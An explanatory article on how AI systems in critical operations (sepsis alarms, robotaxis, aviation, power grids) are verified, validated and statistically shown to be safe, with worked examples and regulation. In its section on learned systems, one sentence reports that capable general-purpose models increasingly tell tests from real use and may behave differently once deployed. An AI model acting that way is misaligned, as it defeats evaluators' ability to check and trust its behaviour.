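# Testing and validating AI systems in critical operations, before and after deployment

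## What it means to test AI in critical operations

Testing an AI system for a critical operation means collecting evidence, before release and for as long as the system stays in use, that it does a particular job safely. A critical operation is an activity whose failure can kill or injure people or cut off an essential service. *Load-Bearing*, a paper on American infrastructure (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), contrasts a bank's model, which may send a customer a needless fraud alert when it fails, with a utility's control system, whose failure may leave a town without power or water.

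AI already does critical work in several fields, with very different degrees of autonomy. By September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Most are for radiology, according to MedTech Dive's (2026) tracking of the same list. On the roads, Waymo carries passengers in driverless taxis, and in aviation, control centres use learned models to predict flight paths. The best-known military case is Project Maven, an American programme that applies image recognition to surveillance footage. The Air Force added Maven's tools to an intelligence system already in service, outside the usual acquisition process, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation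 of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force.

Power companies mostly keep AI out of direct control of their equipment. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported that they use it to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but hesitate to go further with tools whose outputs are uneven or impossible to audit. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes a more immediate role in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), with software that gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. The US Energy Department is funding more tools of this kind, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Even advice can be risky, because an operator with seconds to respond may have no time to check it.

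### The basic terms, applied to a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a response to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and it can kill quickly. On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis alarm made by Bayesian Health, a New York company. The software reads 115 items from a patient's electronic record, recalculates within an hour of new data arriving, and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High" to warn that the patient may have sepsis or develop it within 24 hours. Many earlier sepsis tools ran in hospitals as general decision-support software without FDA review, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). The FDA (2026) has published a summary of the evidence for Bayesian Health's tool.

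Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. Bayesian's engineers reviewed the sepsis alarm's code and tested each part, then the joined parts, then the whole system against a list of requirements, and the alarm passed every check. Validation is checking that a system does what its users need under the conditions of real use. The company's study compared the alarm's flags with physicians' later judgement of who had had sepsis, over 7,732 visits to four hospitals. The company had set targets in advance for the share of septic visits flagged and the share of other visits not flagged, and the 95% confidence interval for each had to lie entirely above 80%. The alarm flagged 185 of the 233 septic visits (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%, so it missed the target for septic visits. The FDA still cleared it, based on "the totality of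 device performance".

The US standards agency NIST explains in its *Outline* (2025) for a future standard on AI testing that verification requires only a document to check against, whereas validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting. The terms are still used loosely. In August 2026, NIST was again asking for comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, in its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). A buyer who sees "validated" on a product sheet should therefore ask where the system was validated, on whom and against what.

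Operating conditions are the places, users, inputs and circumstances for which a system is approved. The alarm's conditions cover adults in acute care, from arrival in the emergency department or admission to the end of the stay. The company has not validated it for children, patients in labour or maternity units, anyone who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or trauma patients not yet stabilised. If the flag appeared for a woman in labour, nobody would have evidence of how far to trust the flag.

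Exposure is the amount of use over which an evaluator counts failures, such as miles, patients, hours or decisions. The choice of unit can change how well a system appears to perform. Among the same patients, a sepsis alarm stayed silent in 89.5% of visits without sepsis, but only 221 of its 1,895 flags (11.7%) were correct. A nurse who has to answer the flags gets seven or eight false ones for each correct one. The standard definition of reliability, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes from the international standards bodies, includes both a time interval and a set of conditions, so a claim that a system is "99% reliable" is incomplete if it gives neither.

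A baseline is the performance, usually that of people doing the same work, with which an evaluator compares the system. Hospitals often compare a new alarm with the old one instead. Cleveland Clinic (2025), announcing wider use of the Bayesian alarm, reported a ten-fold drop in false alerts and 46% more identified cases, but an outsider needs the starting figures to interpret either change. The FDA compared the alarm with an earlier product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which clinicians use only for patients they already suspect of having sepsis, so the raw percentages are hard to compare. For example, an alarm might catch 79% of septic visits and wrongly flag 10.5% of the rest. If 3% of patients have sepsis, as in the Bayesian study, about 19% of the visits it flags are septic. If 30% have sepsis and the two rates hold, about 76% of the flagged visits are septic.

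### Why learned systems are harder to test

A conventional program for calculating drug doses follows rules that somebody wrote, and a tester can check it rule by rule. A learned system is built by a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match a set of examples well enough. Developers use this method where they cannot write the rules down, so the tester has no complete specification, such as a list of the correct flag for every possible patient. Even the reference answers in the Bayesian study took work to produce. Software screened out visits with no sign of infection and organ damage, physicians judged the rest, and physicians also reviewed a portion of the screened-out visits to check the screening. A specification can require little more than a certain rate of agreement with those judgements.

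The alarm's behaviour comes from its training data, so reading the code reveals almost nothing about how it will treat a 90-year-old with failing kidneys. The data also reflect local habits, because the alarm's inputs include medications and requests for specialist advice, which depend on what doctors decided as well as how ill the patient was. If doctors at another hospital order these earlier, the alarm would presumably receive different inputs for equally sick patients. The National Academies committee called it "a certainty" that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

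Some systems also give different outputs for the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as typical of AI, but it is mainly about generative systems. Many simpler models, once trained, always return the same score for the same record. Where outputs do vary, a single pass is weak evidence, because a system that gets a given case wrong one time in twenty will still pass a single trial of that case 95% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for the most capable general-purpose models to distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so once deployed.

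There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. If each of the alarm's 115 items could take only two values, normal or abnormal, there would be 2 to the power of 115 combinations, or about 4 followed by 34 zeros. A computer checking a billion a second would need nearly a hundred million times the age of the universe. Ordinary software also has an enormous number of possible inputs, but testers can use its written rules to group them. If the code treats every temperature above 38 degrees alike, testing a few values near the threshold covers the rest. Testers cannot rely on such groupings with a learned model, because two nearly identical patients may fall on opposite sides of a boundary that no one specified.

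Mathematical proof that a program meets its specification would remove the need to test every possible input, but NIST judges such proof generally infeasible for large models. Testers must instead use a sample of cases to estimate how likely the system is to perform correctly. How well that estimate applies in operation depends on how closely the sampled cases resemble the ones the system will encounter.

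### Model, system and operation

"The AI works" can refer to any of three things. One is the model, the trained algorithm by itself, which takes in numbers and produces a risk score. It can be tested with stored records alone. For the alarm, these tests included altering input values to mimic measurement error and removing inputs to mimic missing results.

The system includes the model and everything that supplies its input or carries its output. In a car, that includes the sensors. In a hospital, it includes the link to the record software, the web application and the screen. Even with an excellent model, the system fails if the laboratory feed stops or the hospital sends temperatures in Fahrenheit to software that expects Celsius. Engineers usually test each part of a complicated system alone and then test the connections. NIST explains that this works less well with AI because a model's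 behaviour is hard to predict, which makes its effect on the parts built on top of it hard to predict as well. Knowledge is also split between organisations, since the developer may never see how the customer uses the model and the customer cannot see inside it.

The operation also includes the staff and their procedures. An alarm helps a patient only if a nurse notices the flag, believes it, and gets a doctor to order treatment. MemorialCare, a hospital group that uses the Bayesian alarm, had its emergency, ward and intensive-care staff design the response with the company before switching it on. Its physician leader, James Leo, told MedCity News that the death rate fell by 3.6 percentage points when clinicians engaged with the flag. Healthcare Dive reported on a 2022 study in which septic patients died less often in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Neither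 result proves that the alarm saved those lives. Clinicians chose which flags to answer promptly, and the patients they reached first may have had more obvious symptoms or been on quieter wards. Comparing similar hospitals with and without the alarm would give better evidence about the operation, and work on stored records cannot replace that comparison.

The US Air Force has long made this distinction. Developmental testing checks that equipment meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks that representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to combat. For about 70 years the Air Force ran these as separate phases, and equipment that failed the operational phase went back to the developmental one. The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence does not work for AI, because models need retraining as conditions change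 and every retrained model needs testing again. The two kinds of test are still worth distinguishing, but both have to continue as models are retrained.

### What scale adds

Suppose a system fails harmfully once in a million uses. A team that runs 10,000 tests should expect 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01 failures, so it has roughly a 99% chance of seeing none. If people then use the system ten million times a day, it will fail harmfully an average of ten times a day.

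The perfect record is also weak evidence of how reliable the system is. A system that fails ten times as often, once in 100,000 uses, would still pass all 10,000 tests about nine times in ten. Telling the two apart takes far more trials, and the team needs statistics to work out how many.

A single hospital product could reach ten million uses a day. An alarm that rescored 500 patients every hour would make 12,000 calculations a day in one hospital, and ten million a day across some 830 hospitals of that size. Ten bad calculations out of ten million would not necessarily harm ten patients, since a correct score an hour later might make up for the error. But an error would be much worse than the daily average suggests if it recurred every hour for the same patient, or if it occurred in many hospitals at once because every copy of the product had the same weakness.

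### The sequence of work

No single test is enough, so careful teams gather evidence in an order that limits the harm from anything they miss. They first define the claim they will test: what the system will do, under which operating conditions, how well against which baseline, and over how much exposure. They test offline, on recorded or simulated cases, where mistakes hurt nobody. Next, during silent running, the system works on live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. In a staged release, the team then widens use or loosens supervision step by step, with a test to pass at each step. Once people depend on the system, the team measures results in service, such as deaths, crashes or outages, and compares them with the baseline. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. Besides accuracy, Rao and colleagues include the supporting infrastructure, the way people and the system interact,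 security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people. When the model, the software around it or the way staff use it changes, the team revalidates any part of the claim the change could have affected.

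## Deciding what must be shown before release

Before a team tests anything, it has to turn "the system is safe" into a claim that evidence could refute. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that evaluators often skip this step and start from whatever data they already have. For years, companies testing automated cars in California reported their test mileage and their "disengagements", the occasions when automated driving ended and a person took over. Ranking the companies by these figures could mislead, because each company chose its own routes, and one that tested on quiet suburban roads could easily look better than one that tested downtown. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to choose the claim first and then work out what data it needs.

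### Writing a testable claim

"Our driverless taxis are safer than human drivers" is too vague to test. Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, and its definitions supply most of what a better version needs:

> On surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, our taxis have fewer crashes that kill or seriously injure someone per million rider-only miles than the average human-driven passenger vehicle would have on the same mix of streets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below zero.

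Rider-only miles are miles driven without a human driver, either in the car or remote. Surface streets are roads other than freeways. The claim reflects six choices, any of which a company could have made differently.

| What to settle | In this claim | Another possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A crash involving the taxi, whoever caused it | A blocked fire engine |
| Severity | Death, or an injury that police record as incapacitating | Any injury |
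| Exposure | A million rider-only miles | A million trips |
| Operating conditions | Surface streets in five cities | Freeways, or streets in snow |
| Baseline | The average human-driven passenger vehicle | An attentive, sober driver |
| Confidence | The whole 95% interval below zero | An improvement of at least 20%, with 99% confidence |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles. They had been in about three crashes of this severity, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark, so the data easily support the claim. They had also been in nine head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, compared with an expected 13. That gap could be due to chance, so the same data don't settle whether the taxis have fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

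A testable claim also needs a rule for missing data. Waymo takes the severity of the worst crashes from police reports, and if it cannot get a report before publication, it marks the case "unknown". If five unknown cases all turned out to be serious, the count would rise from three to eight, still far below 58. If a company's taxis were only slightly better than the baseline, five such cases could reverse the result.

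The team should set the release requirements before it sees any results. According to the National Academies committee, US Air Force test plans contain thresholds, evaluation criteria and the points at which someone must make a decision. The plan should also state what happens if the system misses a target, as the Bayesian sepsis alarm did.

Some evidence cannot be recovered later. If a hospital records every flag but not every patient the alarm scored, it will never be able to calculate how many septic patients the alarm missed. Lin and colleagues therefore want developers to design the data collection before deployment. They also point out that the operator usually holds the best records of exposure and failures but has an interest in the result. Excluding the operator would make many evaluations impossible, so they ask for published definitions and methods, with outside replication where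 feasible.

### Choosing the baseline

Whether an AI system is good enough to release depends on the alternative. Suppose a hypothetical program that reads scans misses 12 cancers in every 100. That is fewer than the average radiologist, who misses 15, but more than a rested specialist (10), the hospital's current software (11), or the average radiologist working with the program (7). All of them raise the same number of false alarms. In a clinic with no radiologist, the alternative may be that nobody reads the scan for weeks. In a hospital that could give the program to its radiologists, letting it work alone would mean five more missed cancers per 100.

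Waymo's public comparison uses the average human driver, which includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. This is defensible for judging whether total harm falls, since those people are on the road and a Waymo taxi may replace some of their driving. It is less reassuring to a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a taxi instead of driving, because the taxi could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than that person's own driving.

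An attentive human is a harder baseline to beat, but researchers have to construct one. Waymo researchers modeled a driver who is consistently "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, tested this model and Waymo's software in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In 16 conflicts where another road user did something unexpected, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model.

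If the software had instead prevented nine of the 16, it would have failed against the attentive model but still looked excellent beside the original drivers, who had prevented none. The original drivers were bound to score zero because the researchers had drawn the cases from fatal crashes.

The attentive baseline has limits too. The test covered only sixteen conflicts, and Waymo both built the model and ran the test. The model driver entered each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, which isolates the last-second reaction but leaves out the skill of avoiding conflicts in the first place. The comparison also depends heavily on the model driver's reaction time, because a longer one makes the baseline easier for the automated system to beat. UN rules for automated lane keeping on highways use fixed response times. Scanlon and colleagues object that real response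 times vary with the situation, such as how fast another vehicle is closing in.

A third possible baseline is the best alternative already available, which for a taxi passenger may be a bus. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that cars driven by people are far more dangerous than mass transit. If robotaxis were only as safe as human drivers and drew their passengers from buses and trains, more people would die, but a comparison with human drivers would not show the increase.

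The last option is a human with AI assistance. Many human drivers now have automatic emergency braking, and Scanlon and colleagues cite insurance studies in which it reduced front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's advantage is smaller in these crashes than in most other types. It has 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, compared with 96% fewer at intersections. The advantage would probably shrink further if Waymo were compared with new cars that have automatic braking rather than with the average car on the road.

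European rules leave much of the choice of baseline open. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), both UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving use human performance as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties the comparison to the system's own operating conditions. A team that has the choice would do well to report at least two baselines: the arrangement the system will replace and the best alternative its users could have.

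### Average rates and rules that must hold every time

A target such as "fewer serious injuries per million miles than human drivers" limits total harm but permits any particular failure, provided that the total stays low enough. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. A city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, would then have 50, 40 of them pedestrians. The average would be much better, but the added deaths would all be among pedestrians, who gained nothing from the technology.

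A dangerous behaviour repeated by every car with the same software is a different kind of problem from scattered, unrelated errors. Once the company knows about it, each further injury is foreseeable and preventable. Koopman and Widen give the example of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They grant that a study might find that rolling stops reduce rear-end collisions and so improve safety overall. They think people would still regard the system as unreasonably dangerous, because it automates breaking the law, and that its maker would risk a negligence claim if a car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), oversaw a recall of the actual system. NHTSA has historically looked for patterns of harm that it can link to a defect, without weighing them against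 the vehicle's overall safety record.

Crash statistics omit some harms. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. None definitively injured anyone, but a stopped car can delay a fire engine without a collision. Eleven of the incidents happened in or around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the busiest emergency services in the country.

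Strict rules have drawbacks. A car that may never cross a solid line will wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry. A rule can also block the release of a system that would have saved lives, and testing cannot prove that a system will never break a rule. In practice, a team can write the rule into the specification, test it in chosen situations, and agree in advance that one confirmed breach will stop the release. For example, a rule might require a car that has hit a person to stay still until it has located them. In 2023, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person underneath.

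*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes combining rules with averages in two stages. The system is first checked against fixed rules, and if it breaks one, it fails and the evaluation ends. If it passes, it goes on to tests that weigh the likelihood of harm against its severity.

Waymo relies more on judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 12 criteria the company reviews before each release. One compares predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. Another sets target rates for improper stops and stranded cars. Others deal with single events; under one of these, engineers assess every escalated software bug by the worst outcome it could plausibly cause. No criterion formally outranks another, and one failing indicator seldom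 decides whether a release goes ahead. However, single events have blocked releases and led Waymo to restrict cars already in service.

Waymo's method allows sensible exceptions, such as crossing the line to pass a lorry, but the two-stage method is much easier for an outsider to check. Waymo's paper leaves out the numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, so a reader cannot tell how good a result on one criterion must be to offset a poor result on another.

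### How a safety case works

A team that has evidence on 12 criteria still has to explain, in a safety case, why the evidence as a whole justifies release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. The standard gives long lists of things to consider and criteria for judging the result, but lets the developer choose the form of the argument and define "safe". Koopman and Widen point out that this gives developers considerable latitude, so a reviewer should examine the definition before the evidence.

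*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how Waymo writes its own safety case. The top-level claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides this claim among three sources of danger: the vehicle's design (a blind spot between sensors), its driving (passing too close to a cyclist) and the surrounding service (an intruder getting into the car). Each testing method then has its own branch of the argument.

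In the branch for collision avoidance, for example, the *claim* is that the taxi responds to other people's sudden mistakes at least as well as the attentive model driver. The *argument* has two parts, because a reader could reject either one. The first must justify the criterion by explaining why the attentive model is a reasonable standard and why results are compared by groups of similar situations. The second must show that the taxi meets the criterion. The *evidence* for the second part includes the simulation results and an account of how the team produced them, because even excellent results prove little if the simulator is inaccurate.

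The method's *limitations* are that it covers only conflicts that someone else started, with the taxi in full working order, and that it provides weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. Other branches of the safety case have to fill those gaps. A good safety case makes the gaps visible, so that a reviewer can check whether any branch covers, for example, a taxi that has a failed sensor and started the conflict itself.

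The final step is to look for doubts, which specialists call defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a real crash that the attentive driver would have avoided. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim, such as a discovery that simulated pedestrians never hesitate at the kerb. The claim may still be true, but the simulations no longer establish it. The team answers a doubt by adding claims and evidence or by narrowing the original claim. Specialists disagree about how much confidence an answered doubt should add, according to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Answering 50 doubts might mean that the case is robust, or it might mean that the system has many problems, including some that the team has not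 found.

At Waymo, the people in charge of each method report on it, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also cap the fleet's mileage and divide it among cities, for example to limit driving where the weather is less predictable. Other companies do this differently. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had "no consensus" on how to build the case for readiness.

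### The problem of confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons to think so. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made this criticism in a 2020 white paper, which Favarò and colleagues discussed in 2023. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* links this bias to severe accidents. One worry is that companies write safety cases after the design is finished and include only favourable material. Another is that many safety cases are tree diagrams in which separate claims support the one above, and this layout can lead readers to overlook how one failure affects several branches.

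Part of Waymo's reply is procedural. Its table has columns for limitations and counter-arguments. Safety specialists write the case separately from the people who run the tests, and an additional internal reviewer looks for bias. These precautions are useful, but everyone involved works for Waymo. The counter-argument column records only the alternatives the team considered and why it rejected them. This is a good way to question a choice of method, but it doesn't require anyone to argue that the taxis are unsafe.

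*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for reforming safety cases, goes further. It accepts that outside reviewers are a good defence, but notes that they usually arrive late and only occasionally. It proposes that the people writing a safety case search for defeaters throughout the work and record what they find. They can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is *not* safe. This is the most direct answer to Leveson, provided that those writing the counter-case have enough time and the authority to have their objections acted on. Published practice seems to lag well behind. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of literature and often found partial safety cases that didn't mention defeaters.

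In November 2025, Waymo announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme (Waymo, 2025). The auditors read the company's policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme met an international standard for safety cases. This is evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process, but even a fully successful audit of this kind could miss a target that was too lenient.

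### What regulators require

A developer's own standard of proof matters most where the law asks for little, and the law varies greatly between sectors.

Aviation regulators ask for the most evidence about how developers build a system. They expect developers to trace conventional code back to written requirements. For trained models, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance. Developers must show that their data cover the intended operating conditions, that the model works on data not used in training, and that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work on a joint machine learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to give manufacturers a common way to produce this evidence. Systems must also meet aviation's existing numerical limits on dangerous failures.

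The FDA clears most AI medical devices by finding them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The baseline is thus an existing product, as it was for the Bayesian alarm, and the maker often doesn't need a prospective study, which follows patients forward from the start. Eric Wu and colleagues, writing in *Nature Medicine* in 2021, examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2020. The makers of 126 had submitted only retrospective studies, which use existing data. That count is old and predates most of the devices on the FDA's current list, but it shows that clearance alone doesn't prove that a device has helped patients. The FDA can also approve some planned changes to a model in advance.

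American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it later finds a violation or a dangerous defect. Those standards mostly concern conventional equipment, as Koopman and Widen note, so a company can meet them without showing that its software drives well. States may add their own requirements. California's motor vehicle department approved an expansion of Waymo's operating conditions on 21 November 2025, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* then asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. In Europe, EU and UN rules require an authority to examine the evidence and approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, whereas NHTSA mostly acts on what happens after release.

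The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. Providers will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and state how accurate the system is, though the Act sets no general accuracy threshold. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those in power supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. Cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own sector's rules. Even after December 2027, a company that supplies safety software to a power grid will generally be able to assess its own compliance without an outside check.

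## How many trials a safety claim needs

A developer or regulator checking a safety claim has to know how much testing is enough to support it. That depends mostly on how rare the failures are meant to be. The arithmetic is simplest when a test has no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability p of failing on every trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long run without failures would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is:

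> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen trials, this bound is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 100 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. After 10,000, the bound is about one failure in 3,300 trials. To claim a rate below one in a million, a team needs three million trials without a failure.

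At 95% confidence, a system that is worse than the claimed rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a system which passed is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test. If a company tests 100 designs that all fall just short of the target, about five will pass, and all five will be inadequate.

When failures do occur, evaluators use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of a given number of rare, independent events when the average number is known. After k failures, the evaluator finds the largest average that would still produce k or fewer failures at least 5% of the time. This average is half the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom, which statistical software can compute. The evaluator then divides it by the exposure, measured in trials, miles or hours,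 to get an upper limit on the failure rate.

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the average number | Trials needed to claim at most 1 failure in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 77,500 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 169,600 |

A team has to fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose it plans 30,000 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 47,400 trials without seeing another. The team has given the system two chances to pass, so the result is weaker support for the claim than the table suggests. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass at one of the two points 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

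### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied this arithmetic to automated cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Showing the same for more common harms would take much less driving, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

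The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough, but a car slightly worse than human drivers would pass about half the time.

Even a good car could easily fail the 275-million-mile test. Human drivers average three deaths over that distance, so a car as safe as they are has only a 5% chance of finishing without a death. A car twice as safe would fail 78% of the time, and a car ten times as safe would fail 26%.

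Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes far more driving because the two death rates are so similar. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43. Chance alone makes a count of 43 vary by 6 or 7 up or down, and 95% confidence requires a gap of about 1.6 times that variation. The expected gap of 11 deaths only just meets this requirement, so the car would have a 50% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, Kalra and Paddock calculate 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100 cars. If the car were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles.

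These figures are based on a fixed, exactly known human death rate, but the rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, partly because cars improved. A company could therefore spend years proving that its cars beat an outdated baseline. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release. Waymo's taxis have since driven nearly 275 million rider-only miles, but in service rather than before release.

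### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

The most quoted safety target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why such a strict target is reasonable. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it allows about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official target excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that if it was derived from an analysis of the risk to passengers, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design errors.

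By the rule of three, supporting a target of one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years to log those hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

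Projecting a trend from test results to predict when a program will reach its target does not avoid the wait. The program fails less often as testers find and fix bugs, but the most frequent bugs appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it lowers the failure rate less. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to results from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. According to the fitted curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in a military-style command system, where the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

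Redundancy is another possible way to reduce the testing needed. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the majority decides, the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong together. If each version fails once in a million inputs and their errors are unrelated, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. Nobody could confirm that figure directly, but it follows from the three individual rates. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm that the errors are unrelated either. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too.

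Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system makes one decision a day and a tester can replay each decision in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so replaying them saves no time. But an emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor acts only when something has gone wrong. The target for one such system at the British power station Sizewell B was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The rule-of-three arithmetic gives about 46,000 simulated demands for 99% confidence, which is practical.

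In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. With such tests, the main doubt is about the test equipment and the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each answer was right. They also denied that their earlier paper had set a universal limit on what a team can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence the team can gather.

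Regulators have dealt with the gap in two ways. Aviation guidance at the time relied on good development practice and set no numerical requirement for software errors, which Littlewood and Strigini called an "insufficient method of certification". Under British nuclear guidance, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushes them to add separate protection that doesn't depend on the same software.

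### Starting from what is already known

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian methods take into account what a team knew before the test. The evaluator starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. When failures are rare or absent, the prior strongly affects the answer. Littlewood and Strigini show that an evaluator who starts from complete ignorance and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give the system only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

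Few engineers can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the RAND problem, using the example of a company that was 90% confident, before road testing, that its cars caused deaths at no more than one-hundredth of the human rate. The least favourable possibility for the other 10% is that the cars are only just worse than human drivers, because testing is least likely to reveal such a small difference.

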